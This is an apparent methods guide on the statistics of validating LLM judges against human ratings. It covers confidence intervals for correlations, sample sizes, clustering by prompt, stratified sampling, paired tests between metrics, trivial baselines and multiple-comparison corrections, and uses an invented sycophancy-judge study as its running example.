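Deutsch and colleagues made this argument in a 2022 study using two sets of rated summaries. A survey of published papers found that new systems typically improved on earlier ones by about 0.5 points on ROUGE, a metric that counts words shared with a reference summary. Across all pairs of systems, Kendall's tau between ROUGE and human ratings was 0.45 on one dataset and 0.73 on the other. Across pairs that differed by no more than 0.5 points, it was 0.08 and 0.0. For BERTScore, a newer metric, tau on the first dataset was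 0.77 across all pairs and 0.42 across the closest fifth. Most of ROUGE's agreement with human ratings therefore came from pairs that were easy to separate.

A low correlation on close models can reflect weak human evidence as well as a weak metric, as Deutsch and colleagues partly concede. The first dataset's 16 systems form 120 pairs, so the closest fifth contained only 24. Human ratings may also be too noisy to order such similar systems. In the invented study, the variances assumed above imply that the human averages would correctly order two models with a true difference of 0.1 points only about 65% of the time. Even a judge that scored every model at its true average would then have a tau of only about 0.3 with the human ranking on such pairs.

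Mathur and colleagues found a related problem with small groups of systems. Earlier results had suggested that metrics failed on the best translation systems. When they calculated correlations over each set of four consecutive systems in the human ranking, the results were unstable at all levels of quality. For German to English, BLEU's correlation with human scores was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four. They concluded that they had too few systems to tell whether metrics became less reliable as translation improved.

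Using all models gives more data and tests whether the metric detects a serious failure. This matters in safety work, where a team may need to catch one unusually sycophantic model among several acceptable ones. But someone still has to choose which models to include, and Shayegh and colleagues showed that this choice can change which metric ranks highest. Without collecting new ratings, they created artificial translation systems by sorting the existing translations of each sentence by accuracy of meaning or by fluency. One artificial system got the best translation of every sentence, another got the second best, and so on.

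With the original systems, the metric CometKiwi 22 XXL had a pairwise accuracy of 0.889, and the researchers' own version of MetricX had 0.862. With artificial systems that varied about as much in meaning as in fluency, MetricX did better, with 0.833 to CometKiwi's 0.805. Shayegh and colleagues say that whether to correct for the choice of systems depends on the application. A team that used this method to study sycophancy would also have to sort replies by one rater's scores and compare the artificial models using other raters' scores. Otherwise, the "best" model would consist partly of replies whose scores were too high by chance.

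WMT's history, as described by Thompson and colleagues, shows how hard it is to solve this problem by changing the coefficient. Spearman's coefficient penalised a swap between two nearly equal systems as heavily as a swap between very different ones, so the organisers moved to Pearson's in 2014. Outlying systems then had too much influence, which was one reason WMT adopted pairwise accuracy in 2021. Pairwise accuracy again ignored the size of differences, so WMT replaced it with soft pairwise accuracy in 2024. Outliers have limited influence on this measure because it uses p-values, which lie between 0 and 1. But if most pairs in a study are far apart, it still doesn't show how a metric performs on close pairs.

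It is best to include the full range of models that people will use the judge on, and to report results separately for large and small differences between them. Deutsch and colleagues recommend this kind of breakdown, and also suggest having people compare similar systems' outputs directly instead of spreading ratings over systems of very different quality. Hyeon and colleagues' study shows why the breakdown is useful. Their configurations' overall benchmark scores ranged from 4.5 to 7.7, but the 12 built on the largest models all scored between 7.4 and 7.7. Despite the high overall correlations, the human and judge top-ten lists shared only seven or eight configurations.

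The sycophancy team has too few models for such a breakdown, since only two or three of its ten pairs might be closely matched. It can plot each of the five models' average human rating against its average judge score, with error bars, and limit its claim to pairs that the human ratings clearly separate. If it needs the judge to choose between two similar models, the most useful evidence would be more human ratings of those models' replies to the same prompts.

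## How many items a study needs

The 0.60 in the invented study comes from 300 replies, and another 300 would have given a slightly different figure. A team can plan for precision, by collecting enough items to make the confidence interval narrow, or for power, by collecting enough to give a test a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting a correlation of some assumed size. Planning for power tends to produce much smaller samples because the usual test checks only whether the correlation differs from zero.

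### The interval for a correlation

A correlation can't exceed 1, so the true value behind an estimate of 0.86 can be much lower but only a little higher. Fisher's z transformation deals with this by stretching the ends of the scale:

z = ½ × ln( (1 + r) / (1 − r) )

The 95% limits are z − 1.96 × SE and z + 1.96 × SE, where SE is the standard error. Each limit then converts back to a correlation:

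r = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1)

For Pearson's coefficient with n items, SE is 1/√(n − 3). Ranks need a slightly larger value, and Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, proposed

SE for Spearman = √( (1 + r²/2) / (n − 3) ).

In simulations with a true correlation of 0.8 and 50 items, 95% intervals contained the true value 93.2% of the time with an older formula and 95.5% of the time with the new one.

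Bloom's validation used 40 hand-labelled transcripts, and Gupta and colleagues report its correlations without confidence intervals. Claude Opus 4.1's correlation was 0.86, so z is 1.29 and SE is 0.19, which gives an interval from 0.72 to 0.93. Claude Sonnet 4.5's correlation of 0.75 has an interval from 0.54 to 0.87. For o4-mini's 0.27, the interval runs from −0.05 to 0.54, so 40 transcripts are too few to tell whether its scores are unrelated to the human labels or moderately correlated with them.

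These intervals are approximate. The formula assumes that items are independent and that the scores would be jointly normal after some rescaling that keeps their order. Bloom's transcripts came from across the whole score range, and many must have tied on a ten-point scale.

### Precision and power

The same formula, used in reverse, gives the number of items needed for an interval of a chosen width. To a first approximation, a Spearman correlation ρ with an interval of about ±h needs

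n = (1 + ρ²/2) × (1 − ρ²)² × (1.96/h)² + 3.

Bonett and Wright then correct this slightly because the interval isn't symmetric. The table shows their results beside the sample size needed to test whether the correlation differs from zero. The last column uses the rule of thumb that 8/r² items give at least 80% power for a Pearson correlation. The rule comes from *Table of sample sizes required*, a reference page from the MRC CBU, a research unit in Cambridge.

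| True correlation | Items for ±0.15 | Items for ±0.10 | Items for ±0.05 | Items for 80% power against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 149 | 334 | 1,331 | 89 |
| 0.6 | 86 | 189 | 746 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 35 | 72 | 269 | 13 |

A study with 23 items would probably detect a nonzero correlation if the judge's true correlation with human ratings were 0.6. But if the observed correlation were 0.60, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.21 to 0.82, a range that includes both unusable and very good judges. Bonett and Wright remark that testing a correlation against zero may not be interesting. It rarely is for alignment metrics, because the scores of a capable language model given the scoring guide will almost always correlate somewhat with human ratings.

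Significant correlations from small studies also tend to be too large. If the true correlation is 0.3 and a study has 23 items, a positive estimate must exceed about 0.41 to be significant, so every significant positive estimate is too high.

A better test compares the correlation with the lowest value that would make the judge useful. Suppose the sycophancy team sets this minimum at 0.50. For an 80% chance that the whole interval lies above 0.50, the team needs about 450 independent replies if the true correlation is 0.60, but only about 100 if it is 0.70. The minimum should depend on how the judge will be used. For example, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) studies methods that use a small set of human labels to correct results based on judge scores. Its rule of thumb is that a judge is worthwhile if its squared correlation with human ratings is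 at least 0.4, and too poor to use below 0.2. Those values correspond to correlations of 0.63 and 0.45, so the invented judge falls between them.

The team should base the sample size on the correlation it expects to observe, which depends on the number of ratings per item. In the invented study that is 0.60, not the 0.73 obtained after correcting for rater noise. The correction also widens the interval, because it divides both limits by the ceiling of 0.82. To estimate the corrected correlation to within 0.10, the team would need about 280 independent replies, compared with 189 for the uncorrected one, even if it knew the raters' reliability exactly.

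Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient need about the same number of items to measure the same underlying relationship with equal precision. The table in Bonett and Wright's paper lists fewer items for tau, with 122 enough to estimate a tau of 0.4 to within ±0.10. But tau tends to be lower than Spearman's coefficient, and ±0.10 in tau corresponds to about ±0.13 in Spearman's coefficient.

Some studies set the sample as a share of the outputs. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) had people check a random 5% of one model's answers, or 198 answers, stratified by topic and user attribute. The judge's Spearman correlations with the mean human ratings were 0.557 for how technical an answer was and 0.423 for how helpful it was. If the answers were independent, the confidence intervals would be about 0.44 to 0.65 and 0.30 to 0.54. A sample of 198 is reasonable, but precision depends mainly on the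 number of items, not their share of the outputs. With 400 outputs, a 5% sample would be only 20 items and would give an almost worthless estimate.

#### Underpowered human evaluations in 2020

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020), the standard warning about statistical power, surveyed human evaluations from a 2019 conference on language processing. It covered 117 comparisons in which people rated a new system and the best existing one. In 69% of them, people rated 100 items or fewer, and 57% of the experiments collected three ratings per item.

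Card and colleagues used several large datasets to estimate how much ratings vary between items and between raters, then simulated experiments with that variation. With the more typical, noisier data, a study with three raters and 100 items had less than 80% power unless the systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 1.8 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Even with the less noisy data, the same design couldn't reliably detect a difference of 0.05 on the 0 to 1 scale.

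The figures are for comparisons between systems' average ratings, so they don't show how many items a correlation needs. The method is more useful here than the numbers. The sycophancy team could simulate thousands of studies from assumed variances for prompts, models, raters and judge errors, calculate the correlation and its interval in each, and count how often the interval is narrow enough or lies entirely above 0.50. A simulation can include ties and shared prompts, which the formulas leave out. The team should run it with a range of assumed values before collecting ratings. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed result.

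### Replies that share a prompt

The Spearman formula gives an interval from 0.52 to 0.67 for the invented study's 300 replies. This interval is too narrow because the replies come from only 60 prompts, and the five replies to each prompt share its topic, wording and any confusion it causes. If the judge fails to detect that the business plan is weak, it may misjudge all five replies to that prompt, and the formula would treat that one mistake as five independent errors.

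A common adjustment replaces the number of items with an effective sample size:

effective sample = items / (1 + (items per prompt − 1) × within-prompt correlation)

If the within-prompt correlation is 0.3, the effective sample size is 300 / (1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 136, and the interval widens to about 0.47 to 0.71. So the judge's true correlation might be below the team's minimum of 0.50.

This is only an approximation, because the formula was made for averages, where the within-prompt correlation measures how similar the scores are. For a correlation coefficient, it should measure how similar two replies are in how much they raise or lower the coefficient, and that similarity is usually lower. With the variances assumed earlier and normally distributed scores, it would be about 0.07 if the judge's errors were independent across replies, and about 0.24 if every error affected all the replies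 to a prompt. A value of 0.3 is therefore cautious.

Adding replies to the same prompts soon adds little information. With a within-prompt correlation of 0.3, even an unlimited number of replies to 60 prompts would provide no more information than 60/0.3, or 200, independent replies. To reach the 189 in the table with five replies per prompt, the team would need 84 prompts and 420 replies. Writing new prompts usually takes less work than rating more replies, so a team that cares only about item-level correlation should spread its ratings over as many prompts as possible.

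#### Bootstrapping by prompt

The bootstrap avoids having to guess the within-prompt correlation, as long as it resamples whole prompts:

1. Draw 60 prompts at random with replacement, keeping all five replies to each, along with their scores and ratings.
2. Calculate the Spearman correlation over the resulting 300 replies, counting repeated prompts as often as they were drawn.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the interval.

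Resampling the 300 replies individually would again wrongly treat replies to the same prompt as independent. Because each reply keeps its original ratings, this interval doesn't account for how results might vary with a different set of raters. The version described earlier does, because it also resamples raters.

*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to test an automated measure of how relevant documents are to a search query. The study's 46 annotators gave 7,080 grades to 2,268 documents, but the documents came from only 292 queries. Most of its intervals are therefore computed by resampling queries 2,000 times.

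The bootstrap can be unreliable in small samples. Based on simulations, Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. The advice is for comparing systems' scores, not for correlations, but it may still be relevant because the invented study has only 60 independent units. It would be sensible to report both the bootstrap interval and the interval based on 136 effective items, and to investigate if they differ greatly.

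#### Resampling models as well

An interval from resampling only prompts reflects how results might vary with new prompts and the same five models. If the team wants to use the judge on other models, the choice of models adds uncertainty too. In their 2021 study of summarisation metrics, Deutsch and colleagues therefore also resampled systems and inputs together. Each resample draws systems and source documents separately, with replacement, and uses the scores for every combination.

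They tested the methods by splitting both systems and documents into two halves. They calculated a 95% interval for one metric's correlation on the first half, then checked whether it contained the correlation on the second. The table gives the share of successes across three datasets:

| Method | Correlation over system averages | Average correlation within documents |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher interval | 72–87% | 100% |
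| Resample documents | 58–70% | 62–73% |
| Resample systems | 76–81% | 72–73% |
| Resample both | 82–98% | 88–93% |

Deutsch and colleagues want 95% of intervals to contain the correlation measured on the second half of the data, and they prefer to resample both systems and documents. But that correlation is also a noisy estimate. An interval that contains the true value 95% of the time should contain a second, equally noisy estimate only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling both gives intervals that are about right or somewhat too wide. Resampling only documents, the method closest to what most studies do, still gives intervals that are clearly too narrow.

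With five models, the joint bootstrap is crude because a typical resample contains only three or four different models. The sycophancy team would do better to resample only the prompts, state that its interval applies to these five models, and report the correlation for each model separately. If those correlations vary widely, the judge may well do worse on a sixth model.

### The sample-size argument in SHOE

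Few papers explain their sample size, but Noack, Lei and colleagues (2026) do in *SHOE*. They built an automated metric for how similar two descriptions of an action are, such as petting a giraffe and touching one. Five annotators rated 500 pairs of descriptions from 0 to 4, and the metric's Spearman correlation with the ratings was 0.799. In a supplement, the team argues that 500 pairs were enough because the 95% interval is narrow (0.765 to 0.829) and a permutation test against zero gives p < 0.001.

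The interval is the right kind of evidence, but it uses Fisher's formula for Pearson's coefficient. Adjusting for Spearman's coefficient widens it to between 0.759 and 0.833, which is still far more precise than in most validation studies. If the pairs were independent, 269 pairs would have been enough for a margin of ±0.05.

The permutation test adds nothing, since with 500 independent pairs a correlation of about 0.15 would also have given p < 0.001.

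The assumption that items are independent is the weaker part of the argument. The reference descriptions come from a dataset with 117 verbs and 80 objects, so the same words recur. The metric uses one fixed similarity for each pair of verbs and each pair of objects. If the similarity for "hold" and "grasp" is wrong, the same error affects every item that compares them. Resampling by verb would show how much this matters.

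The choice of pairs also affects which correlation the interval estimates. Noack and colleagues generated the comparison descriptions so that roughly equal numbers fell at each of four levels of the metric's own score. An even spread usually raises a correlation, so the true value for a vision model's actual mistakes could lie well outside 0.76 to 0.83. Adding more pairs chosen in the same way would not reveal this difference.

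### Rare behaviours

Choosing items by their automated score is still often the only practical option when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 2% of a model's replies are seriously sycophantic. A random sample of 300 would contain about six such replies. If the judge flagged five of the six, its estimated sensitivity would be 83%, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 97%. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 percentage points, a study would need about 61 seriously sycophantic replies, which would require a random sample of about 3,000.

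Showing that a behaviour is rare takes fewer items than measuring how well a judge detects it. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, calculated how many transcripts someone must read, without finding a flaw, to conclude that fewer than 5% have one. The chance of finding nothing is

(1 − rate × sensitivity)^n.

When 5% of transcripts are flawed, the chance of finding no flaws falls to about 5% after 75 transcripts if the reader catches 80% of flaws, and after about 120 if a scanner catches half of them. These figures assume that transcripts are independent, so a study would need more if one broken tool affected many tasks.

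#### Stratified sampling

A stratified sample divides the items into groups, called strata, and draws a chosen number from each. The judge has already scored everything, so its score is a convenient basis for the groups. Here is another invented example, separate from the 300 replies. The judge has scored 10,000 replies, and the team can afford to have 300 rated:

| Judge's score | Replies | Rated | Rated bad | Weight | Estimated bad replies |
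|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 | 200 | 75 | 45 | 2.7 | 120 |
| 4–6 | 800 | 100 | 6 | 8 | 48 |
| 1–3 | 9,000 | 125 | 0 | 72 | 0 |

The sample contains 51 bad replies, whereas a random sample of 300 would contain about five. Because the sample isn't representative, its raw rates are not reliable estimates for replies in general. In the sample, 17% of replies are bad, and a judge with a cut-off of 7 catches 45 of the 51, or 88%.

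Weighting corrects both figures. Each rated reply counts as many times as there are replies it stands for:

weight = replies in the group / replies rated in the group

The weighted totals give 168 bad replies out of 10,000 (1.7%) and a sensitivity of 120/168 (71%). The judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really bad, is 60% with or without weighting because it depends only on the top group.

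The bottom row is the main weakness. Finding no bad replies among 125 is compatible with a rate of up to about 2.4%, which would mean another 216 bad replies and a sensitivity of only 31%. The bootstrap wouldn't show this, because resampling a group with no bad replies always produces none. The team should calculate an upper limit for that group separately, as here, and collect more ratings for it if the answer matters.

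*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) checked a model that finds mentions of pregnancy in police reports of car crashes. It concentrated on reports to which the model gave a probability between 0.30 and 0.95, where most errors were, and took 100 from above that range and 25 from below. This measures the uncertain range well. But if the model missed a mention in 10% of the reports below that range, a sample of 25 would include none of those misses about 7% of the time, so the design relies on the model being right when it is confident.

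Researchers should fix the number of ratings per group in advance, as in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026). Otherwise, they may keep sampling a group until they like the result.

When the aim is to estimate an average rating, optimizing how human ratings are divided among item types may reduce the number needed only slightly compared with sampling every type at the same rate. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, combines judge scores for every item with human ratings for some of them. In one example, the judge predicts human ratings well for 500 items of one type (a squared correlation of 0.8) and poorly for 500 of another (0.3). To match the precision of 200 human ratings, the best allocation uses 33 ratings of the first type and 61 of the second, or 94 in total. Kim compares this with a poor allocation that requires 195, but by the same formula, sampling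 both types at the same rate would require only about 101.

Kim's formula also shows that a judge only moderately correlated with human ratings contributes little. With 2,000 items scored by the judge and a squared correlation of 0.7, 65 human ratings give the same precision as 200 would without the judge. With the invented judge's squared correlation of 0.36, it would take 133.

#### Reporting a stratified sample

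Some studies leave their stratified results unweighted. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) took 15 items from each of nine models for each type of score, spread evenly over the judge's possible verdicts. It states that the results describe the judges' reliability on that sample, not their average agreement on ordinary output. Readers can't calculate that average without knowing how common each verdict is in ordinary output.

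*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also sampled by the judge's verdict. It reports precision and recall (also called sensitivity) instead of accuracy. The stated reason is that its sampling choices would largely determine accuracy but don't affect precision. This is true of precision if the sample is representative within each verdict, but the sampling does affect recall, which in the invented example was 88% before weighting and 71% after. The study weights the categories to correct for its sampling in a later estimate.

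Weights apply to correlations too. In Pearson's formula, each average and each sum becomes a weighted one. For Spearman's, the ranks should also be weighted, so that they estimate each reply's position among all 10,000. The price is a wider interval, because a few heavily weighted replies dominate. A rough guide to the effective sample is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights),

which is about 153 for the 300 rated replies above. A design that is good for finding bad replies is therefore a poor one for estimating the overall correlation. A team that needs both can rate a random sample for the correlation, then add extra high-scoring replies and use them only for precision and sensitivity.

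## Testing several metrics at once

Teams usually try several judges, or several prompts for one judge, and keep whichever agrees best with the human ratings. Suppose the sycophancy team in the invented study has a second judge score the same 300 replies. Its correlation with the mean rating is 0.52, compared with 0.60 for the original judge. The original judge may be better in general, or it may agree more closely with the raters only on these replies.

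### Comparing two metrics on the same items

The formula for a single Spearman correlation gives intervals of 0.52 to 0.67 for the original judge and 0.43 to 0.60 for the new one. This overlap isn't enough to determine whether the judges differ. Both judges scored the same replies, and the team compares both with the same human ratings, so an unusually easy set of replies would raise both correlations. Because the correlations rise and fall together, the difference between them varies less than it would if they were independent.

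Testing each correlation against zero doesn't settle it either. As Graham and Baldwin (2014) point out in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, one correlation can be significant and another not, without a significant difference between them. They recommend the Williams test, which tests the difference directly. Let a and b be the two judges' correlations with the ratings, c the correlation between the judges' scores, and n the number of items. Then

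t = (a − b) × √( (n − 1)(1 + c) ) / √( 2K(n − 1)/(n − 3) + (a + b)²(1 − c)³/4 ),

K = 1 − a² − b² − c² + 2abc.

The p-value comes from a t distribution with n − 3 degrees of freedom. For 0.60 and 0.52 on 300 replies, it depends heavily on how similar the judges are:

| Correlation between the judges | t | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.7 | 2.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 3.86 | 0.0001 |

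A test that wrongly treated the two correlations as coming from separate samples would give p = 0.16 in every row.

Graham and Baldwin applied the test to metrics from WMT 2012. For a given language pair, only 34% of the metrics were significantly better than BLEU, and none was better for every pair. The metric with the highest correlation for Spanish to English was not significantly better than the next four. Graham and Baldwin also warn against ranking metrics by how many others each one significantly outperforms, because the test has more power for a metric that resembles many others.

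The Williams test assumes normally distributed scores and independent items. The second assumption matters more for the sycophancy team, because its replies share prompts. By the cautious estimate calculated earlier, the 300 replies carry only as much information as 136 independent ones. With that sample size, the p-value in the middle row would rise from 0.03 to 0.13.

#### Resampling tests

The paired bootstrap accounts for both judges scoring the same prompts. It resamples whole prompts, as for a single correlation, but calculates the difference between the two judges' correlations each time. The middle 95% of these differences gives a 95% confidence interval for the true difference. The scores don't have to be normally distributed, but the method needs enough independent prompts that resemble the ones the team cares about.

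A permutation test asks how large a difference would arise if the judges were interchangeable:

1. Convert each judge's scores to ranks, so that both use the same scale.
2. For each prompt, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two judges' scores for all five replies.
3. Recalculate both correlations and the difference between them.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of repeats with a difference at least as large as the real one, in either direction.

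This test assumes exchangeability. As Thompson and colleagues explain, swapping the labels must not change the joint distribution of the scores if the null hypothesis is true. This is a stronger condition than equal correlations. For example, a judge that uses three values and a judge that uses ten aren't exchangeable, even if they predict the ratings equally well.

Deutsch and colleagues (2021) compared the power of all three tests. They made a worse version of ROUGE-1 by scoring only a random share of each summary's words. On a dataset with 16 systems, the Williams test almost never detected the difference between this version and the original. The permutation test detected it most often, and the paired bootstrap had almost no power for correlations across system averages. They attribute the Williams test's failure to ROUGE's modest correlations with human ratings. Among metrics for German-to-English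 translation, where correlations averaged 0.9, the Williams test found significant differences in 81 of 231 pairs. When they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, it found three.

These results aren't a reason for the sycophancy team to prefer the permutation test. Sixteen systems are a small sample for any test, and the simulation measured how often each test found a real difference but not how often it found a false one. The permutation test probably gets some of its power across systems from the swapping itself. After random swaps, each system's average is close to the same blend of both metrics, so the shuffled differences are small whichever systems the study includes. This problem largely disappears for correlations across single replies, but the bootstrap by prompt is still more useful there because its interval shows how much better one judge might be.

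### Trivial baselines

Beating another judge isn't evidence that a judge measures sycophancy, because both may respond to the same surface feature. A study should therefore include baselines that can't detect the property at all, the most obvious being reply length. If word count alone correlated at 0.55 with the human ratings, the judge's 0.60 would be unimpressive. The comparison needs no new replies or ratings, and the same paired tests apply. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a study of how language models build arguments, includes length in all its models of judge scores because judges tend to favour long responses.

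The team can also calculate how much of the judge's correlation remains after accounting for length:

partial correlation = (a − b × c) / √( (1 − b²)(1 − c²) ),

where a is the judge's correlation with the ratings, b is length's correlation with the ratings, and c is the judge's correlation with length. If b were 0.35 and c were 0.50, the judge's 0.60 would fall to 0.52. The adjustment can go too far, though. If flattery makes replies longer, removing the effect of length also removes some real evidence of sycophancy.

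#### Sentinel metrics

Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) developed a more demanding set of baselines in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*. They trained three "sentinel" metrics to predict human ratings of translations from incomplete information. One received only the source text, one only a reference translation, and one only the translation being evaluated. The first two had no access to the translation they were scoring.

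On Chinese-to-English translations from 2023, the source-only sentinel nevertheless ranked fourth by pooled Pearson correlation, counting statistical ties as one rank. It beat COMET, a strong trained metric, and GEMBA-MQM, a judge based on GPT-4. The difficulty of the source text is enough to predict ratings fairly well. When Perrella and colleagues calculated correlations within each source text, the source-only sentinel fell to last place and GEMBA-MQM rose to joint first.

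Some leading metrics may use the same shortcut. The scores of XCOMET-Ensemble, one of the best metrics in the pooled ranking, correlated at 0.75 with the source-only sentinel and at 0.65 with human ratings. Perrella and colleagues acknowledge that similar architecture and training data probably explain part of the correlation with the sentinel. They found more direct evidence in translations longer than 400 characters, which XCOMET-Ensemble almost never scored above 0.9, although people rated many of them as perfect or nearly so.

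A sycophancy study needs a baseline that uses only the prompt. Under the variances assumed earlier, prompts account for half of the real variance between replies in the invented study. A metric that scored each reply by exactly how much sycophancy its prompt tends to draw out, without using the reply itself, would correlate with the mean rating at √(20/60), or 0.58. The judge's correlation of 0.60 is barely higher, although among replies to the same prompt its expected correlation is about 0.43 and the baseline's is zero. To get a realistic version of this baseline, the team could give the judge each prompt without the reply and ask how sycophantic the reply is likely to be.

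Baselines can also reveal a weakness in a statistic. Perrella and colleagues added tiny random amounts to GEMBA-MQM's scores, which broke its ties without changing the order of any other pair. In a hypothetical dataset without human ties, tie-aware accuracy would rank this noisy copy second and the original second to last. The noise contains no information about quality, so the difference comes from how the statistic treats ties.

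For classification, a useful baseline is one that always gives the expected answer. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) had language models check BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence should be more acceptable than the other. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly more than a panel of five people did. But a checker that rarely disagreed with the benchmark's creators would also reach high agreement, and the best model had an F1 of only 0.25 at finding the problem pairs.

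### How false positives accumulate

Suppose the team, in an extension of the invented study, has people rate the replies for five behaviours and tests whether each of four judges predicts each set of ratings better than reply length does. That makes 20 tests. If no judge is really better than length and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

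The tests aren't independent, because the judges score the same replies. If all four judges were identical, there would be only five distinct tests, and the chance of at least one false positive would be 23%. The average number of false positives would still be one, as with independent tests, but they would come in groups of four. Several judges passing together is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent passes.

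Corrections for multiple tests control one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a set of tests, called a family. The false discovery rate is the average share of false positives among the significant results, counted as zero when no result is significant. Controlling the family-wise rate makes sense if wrongly approving even one metric would do harm. Controlling the false discovery rate suits a team that is screening many metrics and will retest those that pass.

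#### Four procedures

Bonferroni's method divides the significance level, here 0.05, by the number of tests, m, and compares every p-value with that threshold. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Both control the family-wise error rate. Benjamini and Hochberg's method controls the false discovery rate. It finds the largest rank i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/m, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

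Here are six invented p-values with the limit that each method sets:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 5 uncorrected | 2 | 3 | 5 |

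Holm's method never finds fewer significant results than Bonferroni's and offers the same protection, so it is the better choice for p-values. Both methods work however the tests depend on one another, because the chance that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, even when the events are related. Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009) are therefore mistaken when they write in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* that Bonferroni's method implicitly assumes independence. The standard guarantee for Benjamini and Hochberg's method, however, does require independence or certain kinds of positive dependence.

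Controlling the false discovery rate at 5% limits the average proportion of false results among those declared significant over repeated studies, including studies with no significant results. Five significant results from one study can include several false ones, especially when the tests are correlated. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a study of language models' preferences, describes 5% control as a guarantee that no more than about 5% of the declared results are expected to be false, which is easy to misread as a limit for each study.

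A max-statistic permutation test controls the family-wise rate and takes account of the correlation between tests. For the 20 comparisons with reply length, the team would:

1. Toss a coin for each prompt and, on heads, swap length with the judge's score in all 20 comparisons at once.
2. Calculate the 20 differences in correlation, each divided by its standard error, and record only the largest.
3. Repeat a few thousand times.
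4. Give each real difference an adjusted p-value equal to the share of repeats whose largest difference was at least as large.

Every repeat preserves the similarity between judges, so the test doesn't count similar judges as separate chances of a false positive. With four identical judges, each p-value would have to be below about 0.01, compared with 0.0025 under Bonferroni. The test still assumes exchangeability, which is doubtful between a judge's ten-point scale and a word count. Converting both to ranks only partly fixes this.

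Arawjo compared 11 strategies in simulations of small AI evaluations. The Romano-Wolf procedure performed best when there were at least 30 items. It applies the max-statistic idea in steps, much as Holm's method refines Bonferroni's. However, the simulations compared average scores, not correlations, and the procedure produced too many false positives on very lopsided pass/fail data.

The correction can't make up for a poor choice of test. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) applied Holm's method to 27 comparisons between one scoring model and several LLM judges. Three results remained significant when the study tested individual pairs. A fourth was significant with bootstrap p-values, but its adjusted p was 0.19 in the test on pairs.

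Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the required sample size less than many researchers fear. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons multiplies it by 2.11. The same calculation for 20 tests at 80% power gives 1.9, so halving the number of tests reduces the number of items needed by only about a tenth.

### Choosing the family

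The result of a correction depends on which tests are grouped into a family, and that grouping should follow from the claim the team plans to make. If the team would announce success when any of its 20 tests is positive, all 20 belong in one family. If it will choose a judge for each behaviour and report each choice as a separate result, five families of four tests are defensible.

A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple testing. Suppose the team will adopt a judge only if it beats the baseline on all five behaviours, each tested at the 5% level. If the judge is really no better than the baseline on one of them, it must pass that test by luck to be adopted, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Requiring more behaviours makes a false approval less likely.

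Researchers often also want to know how many behaviours a judge succeeds on. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017), which deals with comparing two algorithms on many datasets, separates this from the question of which ones. It recommends Holm's method for identifying the datasets where one algorithm outperforms the other, and a related calculation for a lower limit on their number. For the six p-values above, that calculation gives 95% confidence that at least three of the effects are real.

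Different families of tests can be reasonable for the same data. Deutsch and colleagues grouped their tests by the metric they were trying to show was better, then repeated the analysis in an appendix with tests grouped by dataset and type of correlation. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* declares two families before any p-values are examined. One contains comparisons between neighbours in a ranking, which would be 10 tests for 11 judges, and the other contains every pair, which would be 55.

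Rankings of metrics often rest on such a family of tests without showing it. Thompson and colleagues' 21 metrics form 210 pairs, and WMT uses the pairwise tests to group the metrics, working down the ranking. A new group begins at the first metric that differs significantly from any metric already in the current group. Thompson and colleagues warn that two adjacent metrics can therefore fall into different groups without differing significantly from each other. A team choosing between two judges near a group boundary should check the test result for that pair.

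#### Deciding before seeing the ratings

Correcting for multiple tests offers little protection against false positives if a team chooses the family of tests after seeing the p-values, because it can drop the tests that failed and shrink the correction. Unreported analysis choices have the same effect. For example, a team with one judge that can choose among three correlation coefficients and two rules for excluding careless raters has six possible results, even if the paper reports only one.

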